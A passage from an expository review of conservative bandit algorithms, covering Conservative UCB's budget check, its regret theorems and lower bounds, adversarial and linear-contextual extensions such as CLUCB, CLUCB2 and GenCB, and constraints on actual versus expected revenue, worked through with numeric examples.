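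The good arm takes a long time to reach 142 plays, because only one round in ten is a trial and four arms share the trials. Suppose the other three arms have means of 0.4 and every observed average equals the true mean. UCB would then play each of them about 74 times before the good arm reaches 142 plays. That is about 364 trials in all, so the first credit arrives around round 3,640. The credit then grows quickly because of the revaluation. After 200 plays of the good arm, λ is 0.085 and applies to all 200 plays, so the total credit is about 17, enough for 37 more trials of a worthless arm.

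Wu and colleagues also give a narrower interval. The simple formula reserves part of the risk δ for each possible number of plays, as if the averages after 1,000 and 1,001 plays were unrelated. One can instead group the play counts into blocks of growing length, within which the average changes little. The number of blocks grows only with log s, so ψ contains log log s where the simple formula has log s. A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, called this "a little magical" and asked for a proof. The difference between the two formulas is large in the example.

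| Plays of an arm with average 0.6 | λ with the simple formula | λ with the narrower formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

With the narrower formula, the first credit comes after 48 plays, at around round 1,300. An arm's plays no longer need any of the reward budget once λ reaches the required minimum of 0.45, which takes about 790 plays instead of 3,085.

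So the learner waits mostly because it cannot yet prove that it has enough budget, since an arm with a true mean of 0.6 adds 0.15 to the true budget each time the learner plays it. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, tested this by simulating a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of unrestricted UCB, while the regret of ordinary Conservative UCB was much higher.

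### Theorem 2: what the algorithm guarantees

Write L for ψ(n), which is about 76 in the example and grows with the logarithm of n. Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper covers any set of arms with means between 0 and 1 and noise of unit scale. With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the cumulative constraint in every round, and its regret after n rounds is at most

Σ_{i≥1: Δ_i>0} (4L/Δ_i + Δ_i) + 2(K+1)Δ_0/(αμ_0) + (6L/(αμ_0)) Σ_{i≥1} Δ_0 / max{Δ_i, Δ_0 − Δ_i}.

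The first sum is the regret from playing inferior alternatives, and the rest is the regret from playing the default.

The proof first bounds the loss from the alternatives. As in ordinary UCB, the learner plays an inferior arm i at most 4L/Δ_i² + 1 times, because by then its interval is too narrow for it to look best. The budget check doesn't affect this bound, since it can only replace a play of J_t with a play of the default. Multiplying by Δ_i gives the first sum. When some gaps are tiny, that sum is much larger than the actual loss. Because the number of plays is at most about 4L/Δ_i², an arm played T_i times has a gap of at most about 2√(L/T_i) and adds a loss of at most about 2√(L T_i). Over K arms that share n rounds, these losses add up to no more than 2√(nKL).

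It remains to bound the number of default plays, and here the proof looks at the last round τ in which the learner played the default. If the default is not the best arm, it is never the UCB arm, because the best arm's upper end is at least its own mean and therefore above μ_0. So the learner must have played the default because ξ_τ was negative. Writing out ξ_τ < 0 and rearranging gives

αμ_0 T_0 < (1 − α)μ_0 + Σ_{i≥1} T_i ((1 − α)μ_0 − λ_i),

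where the T's count plays before round τ. The left side is everything the default plays have saved. Each term of the sum on the right is the apparent debt of one alternative: the required minimum for the rounds in which the learner played it, less the credit it has earned. If the apparent debts are bounded, so is the number of default plays.

The lower end λ_i is at most two half-widths below the true mean, so the debt of arm i is at most

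((1 − α)μ_0 − μ_i) T_i + 2√(L T_i).

If the arm's mean is below the required minimum, both terms grow with every play. But the learner stops playing such an arm after about 4L/Δ_i² plays, so the arm's debt never exceeds 8L/Δ_i + 2. If the mean is above the minimum, the first term is negative and its size grows in proportion to T_i, while the second term grows only with √T_i, so the debt rises to a peak and then falls. For the best arm, the peak is at most L/(Δ_0 + αμ_0). The proof needs this second argument because the learner can play the best arm any number of times.

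In the example, if the observed average stays at 0.6, the best arm's apparent debt peaks at about 100 after about 810 plays. The algorithm needs about 2,000 plays of the default arm to cover that debt, even though the best arm has been adding to the true budget all along.

Both cases fit under a single bound of 8L/max{Δ_i, Δ_0 − Δ_i} + 2. Adding up the debts, dividing by αμ_0 and multiplying by Δ_0 gives the last two terms of the theorem, except that the theorem has 6 where this argument gives 8. (The printed proof places λ_i at most one half-width below the true mean. It can be two, one because the observed average may be too low and one because the learner subtracts a half-width from it. The correction changes the constant but not the order of the bound.)

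The larger of Δ_i and Δ_0 − Δ_i is always at least Δ_0/2, so each fraction in the last sum is at most 2. The regret is therefore

O(√(nKL) + KL/(αμ_0)).

The first term is what UCB would lose without a constraint. The second is the extra loss from the constraint, which BudgetFirst incurred as a multiple of the first term. With a million rounds, four alternatives and αμ_0 = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, √(nK) is 2,000, so the total loss is 40,000 for BudgetFirst and 2,080 for Conservative UCB. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of order K/(αμ_0) in the worst case.

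The exact bound is much weaker than these orders suggest. Suppose again that the means are 0.5 for the default, 0.6 for the best arm and 0.4 for the other three. For n = 10,000, the theorem, with 8 in place of 6, allows a regret of about 35,000, while always playing the default has a regret of only 1,000. The bound falls below the default's regret after about 500,000 rounds. Before that, the theorem guarantees safety but doesn't show that the algorithm does better than always playing the default.

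The penalty is smaller if the default is nearly optimal and the alternatives are clearly worse. The learner then discards the bad arms quickly and loses little reward on the default plays that build up the budget for testing them. Yang and colleagues later tightened the worst-case penalty to order KΔ_0/(αμ_0(αμ_0 + Δ_0)), up to logarithms, for an algorithm with essentially the same budget check. This is never larger than K/(αμ_0), and is much smaller when Δ_0 is small compared with αμ_0.

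### Counting the rewards received

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) removes the confidence bounds from the budget check. Its learner adds up the rewards it has actually received and tries an alternative if the total would still meet the minimum after a reward of 0. The first trial again comes in round 10. If it returns 0.6, the total is 5.1. The minimum for round 11 is 4.95, so the learner can try another arm immediately, whereas Conservative UCB would not count the 0.6 toward the total.

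Du and colleagues' check protects the total reward received, while Wu and colleagues' check protects the expected total. Du and colleagues guarantee with certainty that the received total never falls below the minimum. This requires rewards that cannot be negative and a default that pays exactly μ_0 every time, or at least an amount within a known range. But their check counts a lucky run of rewards from a poor arm in full, so the expected total may fall below its minimum. Their additive penalty doesn't grow with n, whereas the factor L in Theorem 2 grows with log n.

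Wu and colleagues had used the same kind of check for rewards chosen by an opponent. Their proven bound on the penalty in that case grows with 1/(αμ_0)², and they left open whether a better algorithm or proof would reduce it.

### When the learner does not know the default's mean

A company may not know exactly what its current page earns. In that case the learner also needs a confidence interval for the default, from λ_0 to θ_0, and a different lower bound on the budget:

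ξ′_t = Σ_{i≥1} T_i λ_i + λ_{J_t} + (T_0 − (1 − α)t) θ_0.

The reward from past default plays is T_0 μ_0, and the required minimum is (1 − α)t μ_0. Both are multiples of the unknown μ_0, so the learner subtracts the minimum from the reward before applying a bound. If T_0 − (1 − α)t is negative, a higher μ_0 means a smaller budget, so the upper end θ_0 is the cautious choice. If it is zero or positive, the default plays alone meet the minimum, and the constraint holds whatever μ_0 is.

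In round 10, after nine default plays, T_0 − (1 − α)t = 9 − 9 = 0. The first trial and the next ones therefore come in the same rounds as before, although the learner has only a vague idea of μ_0. If the learner instead used λ_0 for the default plays and θ_0 for the minimum, it would assume that the default is bad when it adds up the reward earned and good when it works out the reward required. With the simple formula, it would then need more than 100,000 default plays before its first trial. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) analyses the same double counting of uncertainty for linear rewards.

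Theorem 5 of the 2016 paper shows that the modified algorithm satisfies the constraint and has regret of the same order. The constant 6 becomes 7 (again before the correction), and the first sum gains a term for the default, which the learner now has to identify as inferior like any other arm. The proof has two cases. If the learner has played the default at most about 4L/Δ_0² times, the standard count for inferior arms accounts for the resulting regret. If it has played the default more often, its estimate of μ_0 is accurate enough for the proof of Theorem 2 to work with small changes.

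### A constraint on the average over all runs

Theorem 2 allows the constraint to fail with probability δ. One might instead require that the expected total, averaged over all possible runs, is at least (1 − α)μ_0 t in every round. Conservative UCB can meet this requirement with a slightly stricter parameter. The learner sets δ = 1/n and replaces α with

α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ).

The expected total reward is at least (1 − α′)μ_0 t in the runs where the confidence intervals hold and at least 0 in the others, so the average is at least (1 − δ)(1 − α′)μ_0 t, which equals (1 − α)μ_0 t. This works as long as α is larger than 1/n by some constant factor. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, α′ is 0.09991, and the only visible effect at the start is to move the first trial from round 10 to round 11. The runs in which the intervals fail add at most δn = 1 to the expected regret.

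### Falling back on a better arm

When ξ_t is negative, Wu and colleagues suggest playing the arm with the highest lower end λ_i instead of the default. This is also safe because the default's lower end is μ_0, so the chosen arm has a mean of at least μ_0 if the intervals are correct. It then adds at least as much to the budget as the default would and loses no more reward.

They recommend this in practice but argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor. The example suggests that this is because the learner seldom needs a fallback by the time it has found a better one. An arm with an average of 0.6 needs about 7,470 plays, or 1,785 with the narrower formula, before its lower end passes 0.5. But its plays stop reducing the budget once its lower end passes 0.45, which takes less than half as many plays.

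Another ICML reviewer asked why the learner shouldn't play the arm with the highest upper end among all those that pass the budget check. Garcelon and colleagues built their 2020 algorithm on that rule. They argue that the learner often already knows the arm with the highest lower end well, so playing it builds up the budget but teaches the learner little. An arm with a higher upper end that still passes the check may both build up the budget and teach the learner more.

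## 2016: what the cumulative constraint costs, and the first objections

Conservative UCB pays for safety with extra regret of order K/(αμ_0), up to logarithms. Theorem 9 of the 2016 paper shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Fix K, n, α and μ_0, and suppose that an algorithm satisfies

E[total reward after n rounds] ≥ (1 − α) μ_0 n

whatever the means of the alternatives are. Then for some choice of those means, its expected regret is at least

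max{ K/((16e + 8)αμ_0), √(Kn)/√(16e + 8) }.

Here e is 2.718…, so the two divisors are about 51.5αμ_0 and 7.2. Wu and colleagues prove the theorem for Gaussian noise of unit variance. They also need room above and below the default for better and worse arms, so they require

min{μ_0, 1 − μ_0} ≥ max{ 1/(2√α), √(e + 1/2) } · √(K/n).

In the running example (μ_0 = 0.5, α = 0.1, four alternatives) with 10,000 rounds, the right side is 0.036, so the condition holds easily.

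The first term in the bound comes from the constraint, and the second is the ordinary regret from learning. In the example, the constraint term is 1.6 and the learning term is 28. The constraint term is larger only when α is below about 0.0056. For a company that can give up 10% of its revenue over 10,000 rounds, the theorem therefore doesn't show that the constraint adds any regret.

### Why a strict limit costs K/(αμ_0)

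The proof starts from a world in which every alternative is worse than the default by the same amount Δ. Each trial of an alternative then loses Δ, and the constraint caps the total loss at αμ_0 n. The proof compares this world with K others, in each of which one alternative is better than the default by Δ and the rest are still worse by Δ.

A learner can only find out which world it is in by playing the arm in question. A standard information argument shows that it needs at least about 1/(4Δ²) plays of that arm to tell the two cases apart reliably. If all the alternatives are bad, testing K of them this thoroughly loses

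K × 1/(4Δ²) × Δ = K/(4Δ).

Wu and colleagues choose Δ = K/(4αμ_0 n), which makes this loss equal to the cap. An algorithm with low regret in all the other worlds would have to exceed the cap in the first one. An algorithm that respects the cap must therefore test some arm too little, and if that arm is the good one, the algorithm loses Δ in most rounds. Its total loss over n rounds is about Δn = K/(4αμ_0), which does not depend on n. The theorem's bound is about a thirteenth of this amount, because the learner may still choose correctly some of the time.

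For example, if α is 0.001, μ_0 is 0.5, and there are four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, the permitted loss is 5 and Δ is 0.2. Each arm needs about six plays, so testing all four uses up the permitted loss. A learner that never finds a good arm loses 2,000. The theorem guarantees a regret of at least 155 in some world, compared with 28 from the ordinary term.

Lattimore's frontier already implied almost the same result. If the regret to the default is at most αμ_0 n, the regret to some alternative must be of order K/(αμ_0). His bound covers learners that don't know μ_0, and Theorem 9 shows that knowing μ_0 doesn't help in the worst case.

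Yang and colleagues later proved a lower bound that matches their tighter penalty up to logarithmic factors and, unlike the 2016 bound, also covers defaults close to the best arm. The proof reuses their budget calculation for BudgetFirst but replaces UCB's upper bound with the regret that no learner can avoid. They note that the 2016 bound requires Δ_0/(αμ_0 + Δ_0) to be at least 0.9. The hard cases in Theorem 9 meet this condition whenever the constraint term is the larger one, because Δ is then at least about 13 times αμ_0, so the two results agree there.

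### One deadline or a limit in every round

The proof of Theorem 9 uses the constraint only in round n, so its lower bound on regret also applies to a learner that may fall far below the limit in earlier rounds, as long as it catches up by the end. Conservative UCB matches that bound up to a logarithmic factor while obeying the limit in every round. Enforcing the limit in every round, rather than only at the end, therefore increases worst-case regret by at most a logarithmic factor.

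That factor and the constants can still be large in practice. In the earlier example, Conservative UCB needed about 3,640 rounds to make the 364 trials that first earned an arm credit. In the other 3,276 rounds it played the default and lost 0.1 each time, about 330 in total. A learner that has to meet the limit only in round 10,000 could make the same trials in the first 364 rounds. It would then be about 8 behind the default, well within the shortfall of 500 permitted at the end.

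A possible compromise is to check the constraint less often. Garcelon and colleagues checked it only at checkpoints fixed in advance, and found that this improved both the regret bound and the experimental results. Such periodic checks may be enough for a company that reports its revenue monthly.

### Rewards chosen by an opponent

The 2016 paper also drops the assumption of fixed means. An opponent who knows the learner's method chooses the alternatives' rewards, anywhere between 0 and 1, but cannot predict the learner's random choices. The default pays exactly μ_0 every time. The constraint now applies to the rewards the learner receives:

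Σ_{s≤t} X_s ≥ (1 − α) μ_0 t for every t,

where X_s is the reward in round s.

Wu and colleagues put a safety wrapper around an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits. Before each round, the wrapper checks whether the rewards received so far already cover the minimum for the coming round. If they do, the base algorithm chooses the arm; otherwise, the learner plays the default. Rewards are never negative, so the constraint holds with certainty.

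The regret bound needs a base algorithm whose regret stays below some function R̂_t in all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorem 7 then bounds the learner's regret by

R̂_n + t_0, where t_0 is the largest t with αμ_0 t ≤ R̂_t + μ_0.

The proof bounds τ, the last round in which the wrapper plays the default. The total reward before that round must have been below (1 − α)μ_0 τ. The default plays earned μ_0 each, and the base algorithm's rounds earned at least μ_0 on average, less its regret, so the total was also at least μ_0(τ − 1) − R̂_τ. Both bounds hold only if αμ_0 τ is below R̂_τ + μ_0, so τ is at most t_0. The theorem allows for a loss of up to 1 in each round until t_0.

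For good base algorithms R̂_t grows roughly like √(Kt), so t_0 is of order K/(αμ_0)², up to logarithms. The penalty with fixed means is of order K/(αμ_0). In the example, these orders are 1,600 and 80. The explicit bound is much larger. With an algorithm by Neu as the base, the penalty is

(49 K log K/(αμ_0)²) · log²(4n²/δ).

For four alternatives and δ = 1/n, the full regret bound falls below n, the most a learner could lose, only after more than 400 million rounds.

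### Is the extra factor real?

Wu and colleagues did not know whether the extra 1/(αμ_0) came from their algorithm, their proof or the problem itself. The problem could plausibly explain it. When means are fixed, playing the default loses a lot of reward only if the best arm is much better, and such an arm quickly makes up for the reward lost in finding it. An opponent can prevent this by keeping the alternatives mediocre while the learner explores, then making one of them highly rewarding when the learner has run out of budget. Since the wrapper's check depends only on past rewards, an opponent who watches the play knows when that happens. This argument covers only one algorithm against a reactive opponent, so it does not establish a lower bound for all algorithms.

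Lattimore's algorithm for adversarial rewards has a penalty of order K/(αμ_0), up to logarithms, if the constraint applies only to the expected total reward at the end of the final round. So if the larger penalty is unavoidable, it must come from requiring the constraint to hold in every round, or from requiring it to hold with certainty instead of on average.

The question still appears to be open in late 2026. Recent work has made more progress on a neighbouring problem, in which the baseline is a random mixture of arms. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the baseline plays every arm with probability at least δ (here an exploration rate, not a risk). Its algorithm adapts Phased Aggression, which gradually moves weight from the baseline to a learning algorithm. The adapted algorithm estimates each arm's cost by dividing the observed cost by the probability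 of playing that arm. Over T rounds, its expected regret to the baseline is at most 1, and its regret to the best arm is of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors.

Lattimore's limit for a single default arm does not apply here because the baseline itself explores, so a learner that follows it keeps getting information about every arm.

Zonlex could turn its problem into theirs by defining its baseline as a mixture that shows the current page 96% of the time and each of four new pages 1% of the time. Even if the new pages earn nothing, this mixture earns 96% of current revenue. After 20 initial plays of the current page, an algorithm that stays within 1 of the mixture meets the 90% limit in every round, in expectation over its own random choices. Its regret is of order 100√T, because δ is 0.01. The constraint therefore multiplies the regret, as it did for BudgetFirst, so this approach doesn't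 settle the 2016 question.

*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) reduces the factor 1/δ to 1/√δ, which would give 10√T in the example, and shows that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. It also allows delayed feedback. Delays are dangerous because a learner may keep playing a harmful arm until the first bad results arrive. The algorithm therefore requires stronger evidence against the baseline before moving weight away from it, with a margin that depends on the total delay.

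*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), a second paper by the same group, covers learners that choose several arms at once and don't know how long they will play. Regret to the baseline grows with log T, and regret to the best choice is of order √T against an opponent and much smaller when the rewards follow a fixed distribution. The baseline must still include every arm with positive probability. The group proves that without this condition, keeping regret to the baseline logarithmic can force regret of order T/log T to the best choice.

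### The 2016 simulations

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms with fixed means of 0.5 for the default, 0.6 for the best arm and 0.4 for the other three. They averaged about 4,000 runs for each data point and set δ to 1/n. In one experiment they varied α from 0 to 1 with n fixed at 10,000, and in the other they varied n with α fixed at 0.1.

Ordinary UCB ignores the constraint, so α has no effect on its performance. Conservative UCB did worse than UCB when α was small, as expected, since a learner with no allowance can only play the default. At α = 0.1, its average regret came close to UCB's as n grew. Wu and colleagues ran one version that was given μ_0 and one that had to estimate it, and their results differed relatively little. Having μ_0 helped even at α = 1, where the constraint has no effect, because the learner had one fewer mean to estimate.

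BudgetFirst had to build up a large budget before it could explore. The earlier estimate of its saving phase implies that it would play the default in all 10,000 rounds for any α below about 0.135.

Unbalanced MOSS had very good expected regret but broke the constraint in early rounds. Wu and colleagues attribute its advantage to the freedom to explore early. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that freedom, because Unbalanced MOSS and Conservative UCB also differ in how much they explore. After 100 plays of an alternative, the exploration bonus in Unbalanced MOSS is about 0.32 for n = 10,000, while the half-width of the confidence interval in Conservative UCB is 0.42 even with the narrower formula. Garcelon and colleagues' test, which gave Conservative UCB its true budget, is better evidence that the constraint itself adds little regret in such a case.

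The 2016 simulations use one set of means, with a default only slightly worse than the best arm. They show that the algorithm works in this ordinary case and that its proven bounds are far too pessimistic there. They provide little evidence about very strict limits or very poor defaults.

### What the reviewers thought

All three public ICML reviewers found the paper clear, but they differed on how much it adds. The first called it "rather incremental", noting its familiar algorithms and proofs and its close relation to Lattimore's work. The second considered the problem important in practice and said the worst-case upper and lower bounds essentially match. The third found the problem well motivated and the bounds nearly optimal, and suggested another reason for a limit in every round: bad service at the start could drive customers away for good.

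The third reviewer's view of the technique was closer to the first reviewer's than the overall verdict suggests. The reviewer wrote that the problem did not look very challenging and that an expert would come up with the same main ideas. The lower bound seemed harder to prove, but Lattimore already had a slightly weaker one. The reviewer also noted the gap between 1/α and 1/α² in the adversarial case.

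The criticism of the technique seems fair, but the paper is more valuable for the problem it defined and the simple test it proposed. Yang and colleagues observe that the later algorithms they surveyed for an unknown Δ_0, including their own, all compute a lower bound on performance and then choose between exploration and the baseline.

### Does a company need a limit on expected or actual revenue?

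The first reviewer's other objection concerned the motivation. Zonlex needs cash to operate, and it can't pay its bills with expected revenue. The reviewer therefore argued that the constraint should apply to the rewards the company actually receives, and doubted that this was equivalent to constraining expected rewards.

A constraint on actual revenue is not equivalent to one on expected revenue. Suppose each visitor to Zonlex's current page has a 50% chance of clicking, and a click pays 1 while no click pays 0. Even if the company never experiments, its actual revenue has a 50% chance of falling below 90% of the expected amount in round 1, and about a one in seven chance of being below that limit after 100 rounds. No learning algorithm can prevent this, because the shortfall comes from the default page itself.

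In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for problems in which actions also affect later situations. They say a learner cannot guarantee that its actual reward will always stay above a fixed fraction of the baseline's actual reward, since even the best policy can be unlucky. The guarantee would need extra slack of order √t after t rounds to allow for bad luck.

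For a busy website, that slack soon becomes small relative to the budget. After 10,000 rounds, the permitted shortfall in the example is 500 clicks, while the standard deviation of the total is at most 50. Zonlex could combine the limit on expected revenue with a cash reserve worth 150 clicks (three standard deviations), about 3% of its revenue over that period. The objection is much stronger for a company with a few large, irregular orders, where one bad month can use up the reserve before the average settles.

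The 2016 wrapper and the algorithm of Du and colleagues can guarantee actual revenue only because they assume that the default's payments are predictable, which is true of a bank deposit but not of clicks on a landing page.

Even a limit on actual revenue differs from the reviewer's example, because a company goes bankrupt when its cash runs out, whatever the default would have earned. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) models this kind of bankruptcy. The learner starts with a budget B, adds its rewards, which may be negative, and must stop permanently once the budget reaches zero. If every arm played alone leads to certain ruin, so does every way of combining them. The analysis therefore assumes that the learner has a positive chance of surviving forever by playing at least one of the arms alone. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (Veroutis and Godin, 2024) still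 describes the problem as open. Its learner trades expected reward against the probability of ruin, so the company must decide how much revenue to give up for a lower risk of bankruptcy.

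## 2016 to 2025: the cumulative constraint in richer problems

Conservative UCB estimates each arm separately and compares a few arms with one default of fixed value. Many companies have a harder problem. An online shop, for example, makes a different default recommendation to each customer, chooses among thousands of products, and should use what it learns about one product to estimate the value of similar ones. Several groups have extended the reward budget to such problems, mostly by changing how the learner estimates the budget. They kept the rule that the learner explores only when the budget can cover the possible loss.

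### CLUCB: one check over the whole ellipsoid

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, use the contextual linear model, in which the actions' feature vectors may differ from customer to customer. In round t a baseline policy proposes one of the available actions, whose expected reward r_t the learner knows. If X_s is the vector of the action played in round s, the constraint is

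Σ_{s≤t} ⟨X_s, θ⟩ ≥ (1 − α) Σ_{s≤t} r_s for every t.

Kazerouni and colleagues argue that a company can know r_t well because it has plenty of data on its current policy. It may still know little about θ. For example, a shop that has always recommended bestsellers knows what they earn but little about what other products would earn.

Their algorithm, CLUCB (conservative linear UCB), first finds the optimistic action, the one with the highest reward under the most favourable θ′ in the confidence ellipsoid. It adds this action's vector to those of all the optimistic actions it has already played, which gives a vector z. It plays the optimistic action if

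(baseline rewards from past baseline rounds) + ⟨z, θ̂⟩ − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z) ≥ (1 − α) Σ_{s≤t} r_s,

and otherwise plays the baseline action. The terms ⟨z, θ̂⟩ − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z) are the smallest total that any θ′ in the ellipsoid allows for the optimistic actions.

A learner that took the worst case for each past action separately would be more pessimistic, because no single θ′ may be that bad for all of them. Suppose the learner has tried each of d coordinate directions equally often, m times in all. The separate allowances for uncertainty add up to about β√(dm), while the joint allowance is about β√m. (β itself contains a factor of √d, so for unrelated arms CLUCB is about as cautious as Conservative UCB.)

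CLUCB can be slower to start because its check doesn't use the lower bound of 0 on mean rewards. If θ and the feature vectors have length at most 1, the learner must initially allow for a reward of −1. With r_t = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first trial then comes in round 30 instead of round 10.

### What CLUCB guarantees

CLUCB updates its ellipsoid only in optimistic rounds. In those rounds it therefore behaves exactly like ordinary linear UCB, which makes the regret easy to split:

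regret ≤ (regret of linear UCB in the optimistic rounds) + n_T Δ_h.

Here n_T is the number of baseline rounds and Δ_h is the largest amount by which the baseline action falls short of the best action in any round. The first part is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

To bound n_T, let r_l be the baseline's lowest expected reward in any round and Δ_l its smallest shortfall. Write G = Δ_l + αr_l, the least by which the best action exceeds the required minimum, and c = R + S√λ, where R is the noise scale and S bounds the length of θ. As in the 2016 proof, one looks at the last baseline round, when the check must have failed. If n baseline rounds came before it, and m counts the optimistic rounds plus the rejected candidate, then

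αr_l n ≤ −Gm + 8dc · log(2m/δ) · √m.

The last term covers both the learner's exploration losses and its uncertainty about the total. The right side has a maximum that does not depend on T, and bounding it gives Theorem 4, which holds for λ at least 1 and at least the squared length of any feature vector:

n_T ≤ 1 + (114 d²c² / (αr_l G)) · [log(62dc / (√δ G))]².

With probability at least 1 − δ, CLUCB satisfies the constraint in every round and plays the baseline no more often than this.

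The constants are very large. For d = 4, R = S = λ = 1, δ = 0.001, r_l = 0.5, α = 0.1 and Δ_l = 0.1, the theorem's upper bound is about 130 million baseline rounds. In the simulations of Kazerouni and colleagues, which also had d = 4 and unit noise, CLUCB's average regret per round approached that of linear UCB within 40,000 rounds. Their problem was easier, though, because the baseline was the 10th best of 100 random arms, and I expect its reward was larger relative to the noise than the 0.5 used here.

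By a rough estimate, it was typically three times the noise scale, so the budget grew much faster. Linear UCB without the check broke the constraint in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially for small α, while CLUCB never did. The arms' features stayed fixed throughout, so these tests provide little evidence about customers who differ.

The constant penalty is a smaller improvement on Conservative UCB, whose penalty grows with log n, than Kazerouni and colleagues suggest. Their constant contains log(1/δ), which becomes log T under the usual choice δ = 1/T, as Du and colleagues point out. The log n in the 2016 theorem for Conservative UCB comes from replacing ψ(T_i) with its largest possible value, ψ(n). For a fixed δ, the number of plays before a bad arm drops out does not depend on n, so a more careful calculation would remove the growth there too.

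### When the baseline's reward is unknown

If the learner doesn't know r_t, it first cancels what appears on both sides of the constraint, as Conservative UCB does. What remains is

(reward from optimistic rounds) + α · (reward from baseline rounds) ≥ (1 − α) · (what the baseline would have earned in the optimistic rounds),

where the optimistic rounds include the one under consideration. The learner bounds the left side from below and the right side from above, and now also learns from the baseline rounds. It still has to know the floor r_l, which it uses whenever its data give a lower value for past baseline rewards.

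The penalty becomes KΔ_h/(αr_l)², with

K = 1 + 256 d²c² · [log(10dc / (αr_l δ^{1/4}))]².

In the example above, this is about four times the penalty for a known baseline. The factor Δ_l + αr_l has become αr_l, so the bound no longer improves when the baseline is clearly worse than the best action. The check also takes the worst θ′ separately on each side, the double counting that Cheng analysed in 2026.

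### CLUCB2: received rewards and periodic checks

Kazerouni and colleagues call their version for unknown baselines CLUCB2. Garcelon and colleagues gave the same name to a different algorithm, and the rest of this section uses it for theirs. It assumes a known baseline and values past exploration by the rewards the learner actually received. Since those rewards include luck, it subtracts an allowance of

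R√(2mℓ) + (2/3)ℓ, with ℓ = log(3m²/δ),

for m non-baseline rounds. This allowance doesn't depend on d, because the learner is only bounding a sum of m noise terms and doesn't need to know which θ produced the rewards. The table compares it with CLUCB's allowance β√m for m = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and R = S = λ = 1.

| Number of features d | CLUCB's allowance (at most) | CLUCB2's allowance |
| --- | --- | --- |
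| 4 | 246 | 211 |
| 35 | 666 | 211 |
| 100 | 1,105 | 211 |

CLUCB2 still needs the ellipsoid to judge the next action, which it has not yet tried. Its second change is to adopt the rule an ICML reviewer had suggested. It plays the most optimistic action that passes the check, or the baseline if that looks better. Garcelon and colleagues could prove only a better constant for the penalty, and they note that comparing algorithms by their worst-case bounds may be misleading.

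Their experiments tested the two changes separately and together. They generated 70 problems with ten arms each, ran a million rounds with α = 0.05, and reported the problem where their algorithm had the smallest advantage. In that problem, the new allowance alone reduced Conservative UCB's regret by 43%, the new choice of arm alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. In linear problems with 100 features, again in the least favourable case, regret fell by 38%, almost entirely because of the new choice of action. This is surprising given the table, but the noise scale was only 0.1, so luck mattered less.

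They also used ratings from Jester, a collection of jokes that 73,421 people had rated. The learner had to discover a new user's taste among 40 jokes, with the 10th best as the baseline and α = 0.01. CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB. The users' tastes came from real ratings, but a linear model with added noise generated their responses, so the test did not measure how the algorithms perform when the linear model is wrong. It also ran for 100,000 rounds per user, far more than a real person would complete.

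The second version of the algorithm has to meet the constraint only every T rounds. Before trying an action, the learner checks whether it could still meet the next checkpoint by playing the baseline from then on. In the running example with T = 100, it can play worthless arms in rounds 1 to 10 and the default in the other 90, for an expected total of 45, exactly the minimum. Under the original rule, it has to spread those ten trials over rounds 10, 20, …, 100. So checkpoints don't initially allow more exploration, but the learner gets the information much sooner.

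When checkpoints are far enough apart, the proven penalty disappears. With d = 4 and the running example's numbers, they must be more than ten billion rounds apart. In experiments on the Jester data, a benefit appeared much earlier, with checkpoints at 5% to 12% of the horizon bringing the regret closer to that of unrestricted linear UCB. The learner must know the schedule. If a manager may check at any moment, the learner must again be safe in every round.

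### Protecting the reward actually received

CLUCB2 needs an allowance for luck because it protects the expected total. Du and colleagues protect the received total, so they can count every reward in full. Their method, GenCB, puts this check around any standard bandit algorithm. Suppose that algorithm has expected regret of at most B(m) after m plays. If N is the number of default plays before the last one, then on average

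αμ_0 N < −(Δ_0 + αμ_0)m + B(m) + F√(m log(N + m)) + 2,

where F is a constant and the square root accounts for luck. The right side again rises and then falls, so the expected regret is at most B(T) + CΔ_0, where C doesn't depend on T.

This requires the base algorithm to count only the rounds in which it chose the arm. In the version for finitely many arms, the exploration bonus is √(2 log m / T_i), where m is that count. The chance of a misleading estimate then shrinks as m grows, and the total expected loss from such estimates stays finite. Fixing δ = 1/T at the start would bring log T back. The constant penalty therefore comes from using log m in the bonus and from bounding the regret on average, and has little to do with protecting received rewards.

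The constant is not small either. With H = Σ 1/Δ_i over the inferior alternatives, the penalty for finitely many arms is of order

HΔ_0/(αμ_0(Δ_0 + αμ_0)) · [log(H/(αμ_0(Δ_0 + αμ_0)))]².

For the usual means of 0.5 for the default, 0.6 for the best arm and 0.4 for each of the other three, that is about 11,500 before multiplying by any hidden constant. Playing the default for 115,000 rounds would lose the same amount.

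Du and colleagues simulated GenCB with up to 144 arms, with means from 0.8 down to 0.2 and a default of 0.7. Its regret was well below that of Conservative UCB, and exceeded that of ordinary UCB by an amount that stopped growing. GenCB and Conservative UCB were meeting different constraints, however, so part of the improvement may come from that difference.

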